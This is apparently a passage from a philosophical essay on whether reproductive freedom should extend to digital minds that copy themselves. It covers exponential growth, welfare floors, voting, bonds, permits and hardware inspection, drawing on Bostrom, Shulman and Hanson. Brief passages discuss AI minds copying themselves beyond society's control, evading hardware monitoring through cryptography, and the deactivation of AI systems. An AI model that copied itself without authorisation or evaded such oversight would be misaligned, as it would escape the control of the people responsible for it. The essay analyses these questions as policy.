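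### Can the right be used up?

Some rights, such as a right to primary education, entitle a person to reach a certain condition and are fulfilled once she reaches it. Other rights protect a freedom that people can use repeatedly, so a novelist who has published one book is just as free to publish another.

Meijers puts the right to be a parent in the first group. He argues that a first child gives someone a parental relationship where she had none, which a second child cannot do. He regards this as a difference in kind, rather than only a gradual decline in what each child adds. The right is fulfilled only if the child grows up healthy, so parents whose only child died could presumably claim it again. Meijers also thinks a second child is valuable, and that the first may have an interest in a sibling. But he believes other considerations, such as the environment, can more easily override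 the claim to a second child.

*On the Human Right to Found a Family* defends a human right to have multiple children. It argues that the case for limits tends to rest on mistaken assumptions about children's moral status, parents' entitlements, or the value of raising a child compared with other activities that harm the environment. The point about value is particularly relevant here because each child is a different person, so parents of two would rarely describe their relationship with the second as more of something they already had.

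In international law, the right to found a family could be a right to reach a certain condition, which one or two children might satisfy. The newer right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have cannot be used up in this way, because a couple with three children still have a decision to make about a fourth. The difference seldom matters much for human parents, since pregnancy, expense and age stop nearly everyone well short of twenty children. A mind that could copy itself in minutes would have none of these limits, so it would matter a great deal whether its first copy used up the right or left it free to make a thousand more.

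## Digital minds: proposals to adapt reproductive freedom to fast copying

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a society of uploads in which one wants to produce "as large a clan as possible". Nobody limits how often this upload may reproduce, so it copies itself as fast as it can. Its copies want the same thing and start copying themselves too. They run on the first upload's computer or on others that it owns or rents. Before long the clan can't pay for the electricity, processing and storage that keep its members alive.

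Two widely accepted norms then conflict. The first is that individuals and couples may decide for themselves whether to have children and how many, which is close to the formula without the word "responsibly". The second is that society must meet a child's basic needs if the parents can't or won't. Extended to everyone, the second norm amounts to a welfare floor, society's guarantee to meet every member's basic needs.

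A copy that starts life with no money has done nothing to forfeit that guarantee, so the state pays its bills. The payments keep it running, and while it runs it makes more copies. If the clan grows faster than the economy, the money runs out however high taxes are. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that uploads then either die or lose some of their freedom to reproduce.

Human societies can usually uphold both norms because human reproduction is slow. A pregnancy takes nine months, a child takes 15 to 20 years to grow up and inherits none of her parents' knowledge, and most parents care a great deal about their children's welfare. None of this has to be true of a copy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore treat reproductive freedom as a "mid-level" principle, a rule that works well under familiar conditions, and they warn against mistaking such rules for "foundational normative truths". On this view,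 reproductive freedom could be right for humans and still need changing for uploads.

An argument that conditions call for limits on reproductive freedom depends on accurate numbers. Chinese officials also made this argument, and their population forecast turned out to be much too high.

### One copy a day

Suppose the upload copies itself once a day and every copy does the same. The clan doubles daily, so after *t* days it has 2^*t* members. It has 1,024 members on day 10, about 1.05 million on day 20, and about 1.07 billion on day 30. On day 33 it has 8.6 billion and outnumbers the human race.

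A welfare budget that can support a million minds is therefore too small from day 20. Doubling the budget delays the shortfall by one day, and multiplying it by a thousand delays it by ten days. Even fast economic growth hardly helps. According to Gizmodo, the economist Robin Hanson thinks that an economy of uploads could double every month. If the budget grew at that rate from the start, the clan would exceed it on day 21.

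A single upload could cause this. In a society of a million uploads, the clan would outnumber everyone else by day 20, even if nobody else wanted a copy. Humans who want large families are much less of a problem. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) mentions the Hutterites, a US religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. If one couple and all their descendants kept up that rate, with 30 years between generations and no early deaths, they would need about 450 years to match today's human population.

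The calculation for uploads assumes that nobody dies, that every copy acts on the wish it started with, and that there is always another computer to run on. Deaths make little difference. The clan would still pass the human population on day 39 if a tenth of it stopped running each day. Copying may also be faster than once a day, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that a population without hardware limits could double in minutes or hours. At one doubling an hour, the clan would pass the human population in 33 hours.

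The supply of hardware makes much more difference. Hanson points out that the upload population can grow only as fast as factories can produce new brains and bodies for it, and only if someone pays the factories. If the supply of computers doubled once a month, the clan would take 33 months to outnumber humanity instead of 33 days, which is still a period in which a human couple might have only two children.

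The copies could also share one computer, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention, but they would have to divide its processing power, so each would run more slowly. If a million copies shared a machine that could run one mind at normal speed, and it had enough memory for them all, each would take more than eleven days to experience one second. The clan's electricity bill would barely rise. But a welfare floor that let minds run this slowly would do little for them, and guaranteeing every mind a reasonable speed would cost more with each copy.

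### What Bostrom and Shulman propose

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider how a society might respond to fast copying, starting with a human case. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. A few of them would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. They expect that societies would then restrict how fast people could reproduce. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover each child's needs, or the state might issue permits under a quota.

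The example is meant to test for prejudice. If people would accept a restriction on humans who had this power, applying it to digital minds with the same power does not discriminate against them for being digital. That seems right, but it leaves open which restriction to choose. A bond lets any parent that can pay decide the number, which favours the rich, while a quota lets someone else decide it, as happened in China.

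Bostrom and Shulman (2023) generalize this in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They think rights such as freedom of reproduction and freedom of speech need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws limit how billionaires can use their freedom of speech. Two beings with the same moral status can still need different rules. Digital minds may need different rules on reproduction from "otherwise equivalent biological minds" because they are so much easier to copy. Bostrom and Shulman offer these ideas "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them officially.

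One reason they give is that fast copying would force a society with a universal safety net, such as a basic income, to regulate reproduction almost at once, which it could otherwise have put off until the distant future. A fund of $8 trillion a year, shared equally among eight billion people, would give each person $1,000. After the clan had grown for 33 days, everyone's share would be less than $500. Ten days later it would be less than a dollar, which might still keep a very cheap digital mind running but would be useless to a human.

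Sharing the fund according to need would be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Nearly all the money should then go to the digital minds if the aim is to buy as much life as possible. To avoid this, a society has to favour humans over beings with at least an equal claim, limit copying, or do some of both.

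Another reason concerns voting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. If every member of the clan copied itself once a day, the clan would outvote an electorate of 50 million on day 26. Bostrom and Shulman add that a political party could also mass-produce minds that reliably supported it. They conclude that a democracy would have to regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

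Changing the voting rule looks easier. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. The 67 million members of the clan on day 26 would have one vote among them, and nobody could win an election by copying themselves. But copies become different from one another over time. A copy that has spent ten years in another city, with its own job and friends, has as good a claim to a vote as anyone else there. Still, if a fairer voting rule can solve the problem, voting is not a strong reason to limit how many copies a mind may make.

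Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that copies made through illegal mass-replication might have less political power than similar minds created lawfully. This would weaken the incentive to make such copies, but it would also penalise them for something their maker did, as China penalised "out-of-plan" children by leaving them unregistered.

Bostrom and Shulman's remaining reason is that whoever makes a digital mind may not care about it. Most human parents love their children, and this protects children better than most laws do. A firm or state that starts another copy of a productive worker may have no such feelings. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want regulation to ensure that every new digital mind can expect an "adequately good" life. They worry about minds that others would treat badly and about minds whose design would make them unhappy.

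This part of their proposal comes closest to the child-first reading, because the limit is for the sake of the mind that would exist. However, it hardly restricts reproductive freedom when the maker is a firm, because the right to decide belongs to couples and individuals, not to companies. A company that copies a worker without asking her takes a decision about her reproduction away from her. So a government could regulate copying by firms very strictly without adapting the right.

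A mind that willingly copies itself into a bad life is a harder case. Bostrom and Shulman do not think its consent is enough, particularly if "an unusually compliant individual can copy itself to form an enormous exploited underclass". They also oppose creating minds that will probably be unhappy, even if those minds would approve of their own existence, since a designer could have built in that approval. But they don't specify how good a life has to be, and neither did the governments that told parents in 1974 to consider their children's needs.

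Enforcement would be intrusive as well. Pregnancy is usually visible, but someone could make and mistreat a million digital minds on a private computer without anyone noticing. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to monitor any hardware capable of running such minds. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches the machine, reports any crime and then forgets everything else. In 2023, however, they thought it would be premature to call for regulation, given how little anyone knew.

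### Hanson's case for many poor copies

Hanson is much more optimistic. He would welcome vast numbers of copies if their lives were worth living, and he expects that most would be.

His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to start without her job, her spouse or her possessions, so she agrees only if it could earn enough to find its life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan out of its wages. Uploads who reason like this keep making copies until pay in their profession falls to about the lowest wage that any one of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers may by then be copies of one woman.

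The lawyer can judge better than any human parent whether the new life is worth starting. Parents can only guess whether their child will be glad to be alive, but the lawyer can ask herself, because the copy will begin with her opinions. Hanson also denies that the copies' low incomes are a sign that something has gone wrong. People today give up money and leisure to have children, and an upload who prefers many poor copies to a single rich one is making a similar choice.

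In this scenario, lack of money eventually stops the copying. Hanson expects uploads who "go wild in copying" to become numerous for a while, then lose out in both wealth and numbers to those who invest more carefully. But this works only if there is no welfare floor, and Hanson avoids the conflict between the two norms by leaving the floor out. If the state supports every copy that goes broke, wild copiers need never lose out, and the careful ones pay for them through their taxes.

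A copy that ran out of money would lose its brain and body. Hanson thinks that evolution would favour uploads who regard this as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their experiences since they were last copied. That attitude is reasonable for a copy that is an hour old, but much less so for one that has lived for twenty years and made friends whom no other copy has met.

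Hanson's model revives the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population able to grow faster than the economy will drive wages down towards subsistence. On the economics website Econlib, a reviewer of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* calls the theory "a colossal failure for centuries" when applied to humans, and "a perennial rationale for savagery", but thinks it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. So one can reject the fears behind India's sterilisation drive and still take the upload clan seriously.

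Hanson tries to reassure his readers that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and still are for a billion people. A critic writing at Econlib (2016) is not reassured, and also doubts that the copies would be much like ordinary people, because only a tiny selection of humans would supply the originals and employers would have every reason to choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life".

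Such workers might sincerely be glad to exist. If the minds that multiply are the ones that value life "even when life is hard or short", as Hanson predicts, nearly every copy will pass his test however harsh its conditions are. The test is still useful for ruling out the creation of minds that would rather not exist, but it can't show that a society has treated its copies decently.

In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson asks people who dislike this future to look at it first from the point of view of those living in it. If they still want to disown it, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

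Hanson also argues against prohibition on practical grounds. If one country banned uploading, another would develop it, and the delay would make the eventual change more sudden. He would prefer governments to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to people whose wages had fallen. Uploads could still decide how many copies to make, though each copy would be more expensive. Hanson admits that the tax would also take money from individually poor copies and give it to humans richer than them.

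### Will there be such minds, and will they have rights?

These proposals will matter only if someone creates digital minds. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, although the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Shiller identifies digital minds by outward traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and an ability to learn, and leaves open whether they would be conscious. Even by this generous standard, they are "largely hypothetical" for now.

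Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does. The most common kinds would probably be virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games, which companies would run for their customers. If so, an upload that wants a huge clan would be unusual, and Bostrom and Shulman's worry about makers without parental feelings would be more urgent.

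Companies already run many instances of the same AI model at once. Operators start these instances, usually to do a job for someone, so no mind is choosing to reproduce. It is also unclear how many minds they would count as. In Shiller's example, one model on one cluster of chips provides conversation for a hundred virtual friends, which might be a hundred minds or only one.

Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same one, and in the second case a right to have children may not cover copying. The welfare problem would remain, though. In their 2023 propositions, they hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so a second instance in pain would be a second reason to help.

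The moral status of today's AI systems is unsettled. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that it was "widely agreed" that the AI systems of their time had none. Shiller thinks current systems might matter morally, but only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some way that isn't obvious. Philosophers also disagree about the test for moral status. Many look for sentience, which includes the capacity to suffer. *Artificial Persons* (2026) instead defends the view that an AI that felt nothing could in principle be a person, if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life.

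Digital minds might also exist and never claim any rights. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, gives several possible reasons. Developers might not create minds with the relevant desires, and some minds might not care about being switched off, in which case a guarantee of continued life would be of little use to them. Companies might also train their systems not to assert rights, to avoid regulation or controversy. The absence of complaints would then not show that the systems had no grievances.

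The law currently gives AI systems no rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) surveys laws and policies from Utah to the European Union and finds "almost universal agreement" that they are objects, like other products. An object can't have a right to found a family, and its owner may generally copy it as often as they like. If some of these systems turned out to be minds, they would have no reproductive freedom, and their owners would have almost complete control over whether and how often they were copied.

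For *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights*, Tomlinson and Torrance (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to propose a list of rights and revise it until all three agreed. None of the 21 articles includes a right to reproduce. The omission is weak evidence that AI systems don't want one, because the models had first read Tomlinson and Torrance's own arguments about AI rights. The first article does protect AI systems from "unwarranted deactivation". If every copy had that protection, someone would have to keep paying for the computer it runs on, so the article could have much the same effect as a welfare floor.

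In *The Rights of Sentient Machines*, Holman (2026), a technology lawyer, adapts the European Convention on Human Rights. He accepts that no sentient machine exists today but considers one inevitable, given how fast AI is improving. Better performance does not prove that sentience is coming, but legislatures still have good reason to settle the rules early. If they waited for the first upload clan, they might have only weeks to act.

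Under Holman's version of Article 12, sentient machines "of sufficient maturity" may form a bond with one another and found a family. The age limit in the human version delays parenthood by many years, but a copy of an adult mind would be mature as soon as it existed. Holman also keeps the Convention's reference to "the national laws governing the exercise of this right", which would give a government wide discretion to regulate copying. The draft has no rule about copies, and because it follows the 1950 Convention, it omits the words "freely and responsibly".

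## What the responsibility clause would ask of a mind that copies itself

No UN text extends the formula to digital minds. The treaties that contain it protect human beings, and the governments that met in Bucharest and Cairo had human families in mind. Anyone who applies the formula to a mind that copies itself is arguing by analogy, and some of the formula's words fit such a mind much better than others.

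The case for trying the analogy rests on two principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The first is that two beings have the same moral status if they work the same way and have the same conscious experience, whether they run on neurons or silicon. The second is that how they came to exist doesn't matter either, so a copy counts as much as a mind that grew up from a baby. If both are right, an upload of a woman who could decide how many children to have has a claim to a similar freedom, unless copying differs from having children in some way that matters.

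### Individuals, children and means

A mind that copies itself needs no partner, so its claim depends on the word "individuals", which the Bucharest conference only narrowly kept. In Cairo, Jordan interpreted "individuals" to mean a married couple, and under that interpretation such a mind would have no claim.

A copy is presumably an individual too, so each act of copying adds someone who can use the right immediately, whereas a human baby can't use it for well over a decade. This also limits the "founding" argument, because even if making a first copy used up the maker's right to found a family, the copy would have an unused right of its own.

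The word "children" is harder to apply, because a copy might be the same person running twice. If so, a limit on copying would restrict how many computers a person may run on at once without affecting her right to have children. Bostrom and Shulman compare closely related copies to the stages of a single life. The law holds a woman of fifty to a contract she signed at forty, and copies might similarly share rights and responsibilities. A group of related copies could then have one right to decide and one allowance between them.

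Promises could also bind copies in a way that they can't bind children. A mother's promise that her daughter will stay childless doesn't bind the daughter, who never agreed to it. But if an upload promises that neither it nor any copy of it will make more than one copy, and then copies itself, the copy remembers making that promise. The copy could object that it is someone else, but this objection is weaker than the daughter's, particularly if the copy also wants to keep the upload's savings and professional licence.

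If a copy is a new person, it still has no childhood and needs no schooling. But like a child, it has needs and exists because of someone else's choice. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that whoever creates an artificial mind may have special duties to it, like a parent's duties to their own child, that they wouldn't have to an identical mind made by someone else. These duties would come from having made the mind, so they would apply even if it is an adult from the start.

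The 1975 version of the formula includes deciding "whether or not to have children", which may be its most useful part for digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could copy a mind against its will inside a private computer, and compare pirating such minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. A right to refuse copying would forbid such copying, and it would not cause a population explosion however many minds used it.

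The right to the "means" of deciding how many children to have fits digital minds badly. For humans, the means are mainly contraceptives, which let people have fewer children. A digital mind that wants to copy itself needs a computer to run the copy on, so a state that supplied computers on request would be paying for population growth that it might later want to limit.

### Why a two-child limit would not carry over

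If every human couple had two children, one for each parent, each generation would be about as large as the last, and since people die, the population would stop growing. A mind that copies itself is a single parent, and it doesn't have to die. A limit of two copies per mind is therefore like a limit of four children per couple in a world without deaths.

Suppose every mind may make *k* copies and makes them all the day after it starts running. If there is one mind at the start, the total after *n* days is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 1, only the newest mind still has a copy left to make, so the population grows by one a day and reaches 31 after 30 days. If *k* is 2, the number of new minds doubles each day, and the total after 30 days is 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion.

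| Limit on each mind | After 10 days | After 20 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| Two copies, on the same day | 2,047 | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion |
| Two copies, a day apart | 232 | 28,656 | 3.5 million |
| No limit, but one copy a day | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion |

Any limit that averages more than one copy per mind allows exponential growth, so a legislature that compromised between one and two, perhaps by letting every two minds share three copies, would only slow it. If the average is below one, each generation of copies is smaller than the last. China's limit of one child per couple corresponds to one copy for every two minds, and under that rule a thousand minds would never become more than two thousand.

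The table also suggests that "spacing" may matter more than "number". If each mind waits a day between its two copies, the total after 30 days falls from 2.1 billion to 3.5 million. A longer wait before the first copy, which is closer to what governments in Cairo called "timing", makes a much bigger difference. If each new mind had to wait 20 years, about as long as a human child takes to grow up, and then made two copies, there would be 63 minds after a century. Humans reproduce slowly and had always had a long wait of this kind, so the governments that wrote the formula could leave spacing to parents.

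A law requiring a wait between copies would have to specify whether it counted calendar years or years as the mind experiences them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, so that one second feels like 17 minutes. It would experience 20 years in about a week. They suggest, without arguing for it, that where the length of an experience matters morally, it should be measured in the mind's own time. But the reason to space copies is to give factories enough calendar time to build computers, so the law should count calendar years. Because a wait of 20 calendar years would feel like 20,000 to the fast upload, the law should set the shortest wait that the supply of computers allows.

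### Children, future children and the community

The 1974 explanation of "responsibly" starts with the needs of living children. For a mind that copies itself, the living children would be the copies it has already made, which need electricity, storage and processing time, and usually some way to pay for them. A human mother who has a fourth child divides her income and attention further, but an extra copy can also take work from the earlier ones, because it has exactly their skills. Bostrom and Shulman note that a set of copies may earn their living from intellectual property that they embody, such as a special technique. If so, each new copy sells the same thing to the same customers.

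A responsible mind should also consider how long its copy is likely to live. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which owners very often erase "obsolete" minds and run newer editions on the same hardware. A mind in that economy could be mature from its first day and able to run for centuries, yet have a very short life expectancy unless someone subsidised it. Hanson's lawyer asks whether her copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, but she should also ask who will pay for the computer once nobody needs her kind of lawyer.

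The responsibility clause that governments wrote in Bucharest mentions couples' own future children, not their grandchildren. That makes sense for humans, since parents can't predict decades ahead how many children their daughter will want. But a mind that wants as many copies as possible can be nearly certain that its copies will want the same. When it makes one copy, it knows that copy will almost certainly make more, so it can't claim to be responsible for just one new mind.

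The responsibility towards the community also changes. Human parents can truthfully say that their third child makes no noticeable difference to the world. But if a mind with a million copies reasons this way, it should expect most of them to reason the same way and act on it the same day. It should therefore consider what would happen if they all made another copy, both as a moral test and as a prediction of what near-identical minds will do.

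As in 1974, the community's needs could also favour growth. A country short of doctors might want its best surgeon to make a thousand copies of herself, and consider her selfish if she refused. If responsibility to the community were enforceable, the country could force her to copy herself as easily as it could forbid it.

### Hardin's argument about conscience

On the voluntary reading, each mind would weigh all this for itself and nobody could overrule it. Garrett Hardin thought this approach would fail even for humans. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, published seven months after the Tehran conference, he argued that appeals to conscience eliminate the conscientious. People who ignore a plea to have fewer children have more of them than people who heed it, and if children take after their parents, each generation contains a larger share of people who ignore such pleas. Hardin thought this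 would happen even if parents passed on the attitude through upbringing rather than genes.

He also blamed the welfare state, because a society that feeds every child makes everyone pay for the largest families. If every family had to live on its own resources, he argued, having too many children would bring its own punishment and society would have no reason to interfere. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning restrictions that most of the people affected accept, as they accept taxes.

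The evidence since then has mostly gone against him. Children take after their parents in family size only slightly. According to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, people aged 40 and over have about 4 per cent more children for each additional sibling. If the average is two children, someone with three extra siblings would have about a quarter of a child more.

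Fertility has fallen almost everywhere. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to James (2026). St. Louis Fed's *Declining Fertility Rates across the World* (2026) reports that births per woman have been falling for decades in both high-income and low-income countries. China and India used force, but rates also fell in countries that did not, such as Thailand. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility may drop below replacement this year for the first time. Their model projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN expects, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026).

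Hardin's argument still has some support, though. In most populations where couples did little to limit births, researchers found almost no link between a mother's family size and her children's. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (Beaujouan and Solaz, 2019) explains that the link appeared as fertility fell, and that researchers have attributed it to individuals gaining control over a matter that society used to decide. So the freedom to choose seems to strengthen the inheritance of family size on which Hardin's argument depends.

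*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which 80 per cent of the population initially prefers small families. If children copy their parents' preferences very faithfully, people who want large families still eventually take over. Fertility stays low only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom similarly thinks that Malthus would eventually be right if human society were "magically frozen" in its present state. But this would take many generations, and society has been changing much faster than that.

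Copying removes both of these protections. A copy starts with its maker's desires, so inheritance is close to perfect, and a generation can last a day. Suppose there are a thousand minds, and 999 make no copies out of concern for the community, while one copies itself daily and its copies do the same. By day 10, that mind and its copies number 1,024 and outnumber the abstainers. By day 20, without any of them dying or changing their minds, the abstainers have fallen from 99.9 per cent of the population to 0.1 per cent.

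Members of the clan could also change their minds. If every willing copier makes one copy a day and a fraction *q* of the clan then loses the wish to continue, the number of willing copiers is multiplied daily by 2(1 − *q*), so it shrinks only if more than half lose the wish every day.

A voluntary policy on human births can work if most people act responsibly. For fast copying, nearly every mind would have to.

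### Copying the restrained

Perfect inheritance could also help, since copies of a restrained mind would be restrained too. A society might therefore create new minds only from originals that had shown restraint. Each new mind would then start with a conscience as reliable as its maker's, which no human upbringing can guarantee.

This would help a great deal at the start but wouldn't solve Hardin's problem. Restrained minds become a smaller share of the population because they make few copies, even if every copy is faithful. To keep up with a clan that doubles every day, they would have to double every day too, and the community would need just as many computers. Choosing the originals carefully makes an unrestrained mind less likely to appear, but minds change with experience, criminals could alter them, and a single unrestrained mind would be enough to cause the problem.

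Restrained minds could be more useful as voters and police. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold a society's rules, including rules on how to design the next generation. Such a majority could vote for a limit and help enforce it. This would be very close to Hardin's mutual coercion. These minds would have to act in the first few days, while they were still a majority.

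Shulman and Bostrom defend building these desires into a mind by arguing that a designer has to give it some desires, that there is no natural default, and that the mind might hold the chosen desires without inner conflict. This defence works better for an AI than for an upload, which already has the desires of a particular human. Weakening an upload's wish for copies without its consent would be a kind of psychological sterilisation.

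### Bonds, permits, waiting periods and hardware

If restraint is not enough, a state that wanted to protect its welfare floor would need to enforce a limit. It could make whoever starts a copy pay for its upkeep in advance. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 a year to run and a safe investment earns 4 per cent after inflation. A bond of $25,000 would then support the copy indefinitely. A mind that saved $5,000 a year could afford a copy every five years, and if its copies saved as much, the clan would double every five years instead of every day.

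The bond addresses the concern about children's needs better than China's fee did, because the money would belong to the copy. China charged parents after the birth and kept the fee, which left the household poorer. But a mind with a billion dollars could start 40,000 fully funded copies in an afternoon. None of them would need welfare, though together they could push down wages or swing a local election. The required sum would also be hard to set, because a copy that expects to support itself might find a year later that its skills were worthless.

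A permit system can fix the total exactly. If a country has enough spare hardware for 10,000 new minds this year, it issues 10,000 permits. The difficulty is deciding who gets them. Officials could favour minds that vote for the government or work without complaint, and if permits were sold, they would go to the rich. An equal allowance of one permit for every mind, including new ones, would be the fairest and would limit growth to the 31 minds in the table. A lottery would also be fair, but it would leave some minds with no copy.

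Waiting periods require less judgement from officials and treat rich and poor alike. They slow a population's growth but don't limit its eventual size. If every mind could copy itself once a year for as long as it ran, one mind and its descendants would outnumber humans in 33 years. The delay would at least give a legislature time to notice and respond.

A clan could ignore any of these rules if nobody checked its computers. Controlling the hardware is the only method that directly stops a copy from running, and the other three depend on it to some extent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing the source code of their digital inspector so everyone can verify how it works. They also concede that better cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

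The threat of punishment might do little by itself, because legal penalties depend on individuals fearing what will happen to them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of minds designed to sacrifice themselves for a common goal would not have this fear, and they suggest directing sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created it. If the group's goal is to grow, the obvious sanction is to refuse it more computers.

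A bond combined with a waiting period seems the best of these options. The bond protects the copy, the waiting period protects everyone else from sudden population growth, and neither requires an official to judge who deserves to reproduce. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, since a clan on a home computer would run very slowly. They would miss a cruel owner who keeps a few minds in a basement, though that is a problem of abuse rather than population.

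### Coercion when no body is involved

In Cairo, governments ruled out coercion in family planning. Much of the case against coercion concerns the body, because officials in India and China enforced limits on births through operations that people did not want. Refusing to let a mind run a copy of itself on a public computer involves no surgery or pregnancy, and is more like refusing planning permission for a house.

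Some methods of enforcement would be as bad as surgical sterilisation, though. Editing a mind to remove its desire for copies would interfere with it more deeply than sterilisation interferes with a person. Deleting an unauthorised copy would kill someone for what their maker did. On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles, an unauthorised copy has the same moral status as an authorised one.

A state could instead pause such a copy and store it until there were enough computers. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing today's most advanced AI systems so that people could revive them later, and suggest budgeting perhaps 0.1 per cent of a system's running costs for storage. Pausing an unwilling mind is reversible, but it is still serious, comparable to putting someone in a coma, so it would be far better to prevent the copy from starting.

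Most of the reasons for protecting this choice that don't depend on having a body also apply to digital minds. Whether to create another mind may be one of the most important decisions a digital mind makes. Officials with quotas would still be tempted to cheat, and secret rules would fail the test in Article 29 of the Universal Declaration. A fine for an extra copy would take money that the copy needs.

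Mistaken forecasts are less damaging in the digital case, because a digital mind does not age. If a government found that it had underestimated the supply of computers, it could lift the limit, and the minds that had waited could make their copies then. An excessive limit would only delay them, whereas many Chinese parents lost the chance to have another child. A temporary limit on copying is therefore considerably easier to justify than a limit on births, provided the minds are still running when it ends.

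Reading the responsibility clause as enforceable is therefore much more plausible for fast copying than it ever was for humans, but only in a narrow form. That form would support an open law that delays new copies and makes their creators pay for them, but not altering minds, deleting copies or withholding care from copies that already exist.

### Who would bear the limits, and who would answer for them

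Even a narrow limit could be imposed on minds with no power to oppose it. Bostrom and Shulman observe that existing AI systems, like infants and most animals, generally can't defend themselves or any interests they have against their creators and users. They would depend on human advocates. India's officials sterilised the people least able to refuse, and digital minds could be even less able to, since someone else may own the computers they run on.

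Shulman and Bostrom test a limit by asking whether humans with the same power would accept it. It is easy to answer yes too quickly, because humans lose nothing by accepting a limit on an ability they don't have. Human voters would also gain from the limit, since it protects their share of welfare payments and political power. Shulman and Bostrom urge anyone who wants special privileges for humans to look first at how earlier societies justified oppressing other groups.

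A fairer law would give digital minds a say in setting the limit and an independent court to appeal to. It would apply to anyone who starts a copy, including a human who uploads herself. It would also need an expiry date, so that the government had to make its case again as hardware became cheaper. These safeguards would not remove the danger, but having no limit would hurt digital minds as well, because a fast-growing clan would compete with others for the same processors and electricity.

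A more basic objection is that companies, not digital minds, may decide when to make copies. The formula would then fit poorly, because the company has no right to decide and the mind cannot exercise its own. Asking a mind to copy itself responsibly would be pointless if it had no choice.

The responsibility could still apply to the company. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI has moral status, its developer and whoever starts a particular instance must both consider its welfare. A company would then have the duties in the 1974 sentence but not the freedom. Limits on companies are therefore much easier to defend than limits on minds, and should probably come first.

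The Catholic Church rejects such rights for AI. Pope Leo XIV told a group of scientists on 30 October that machines are tools, not persons (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the English text, in which the Pope quotes his encyclical's statement that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain". He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

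If AI systems feel nothing and never will, there may be nobody for the 1974 sentence to protect. Unlike the Pope, Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some quite different AIs could be too. Neither side can prove its case yet, and the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. Treating a tool as a person could waste a lot of money and excuse people who should answer for harm, but if the system is a person, treating it as a tool would let its owner copy and erase it at will.

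The Pope's warning about responsibility matters even if he is wrong about consciousness. Suppose a company starts a million copies of a worker, and the law makes each one a person with its own debts and a right to decide whether to make more copies. When the copies can't pay for their electricity, the company could say they are independent adults and the state should look after them. If one of them harms somebody, the victim might be able to sue only a program with no assets.

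A law could give a copy rights and still hold whoever started it liable for its upkeep and, at least at first, for the harm it does. Human children have rights, and their parents still have to support them. A company that started a million copies would then have to post a million bonds, whatever rights the copies had.
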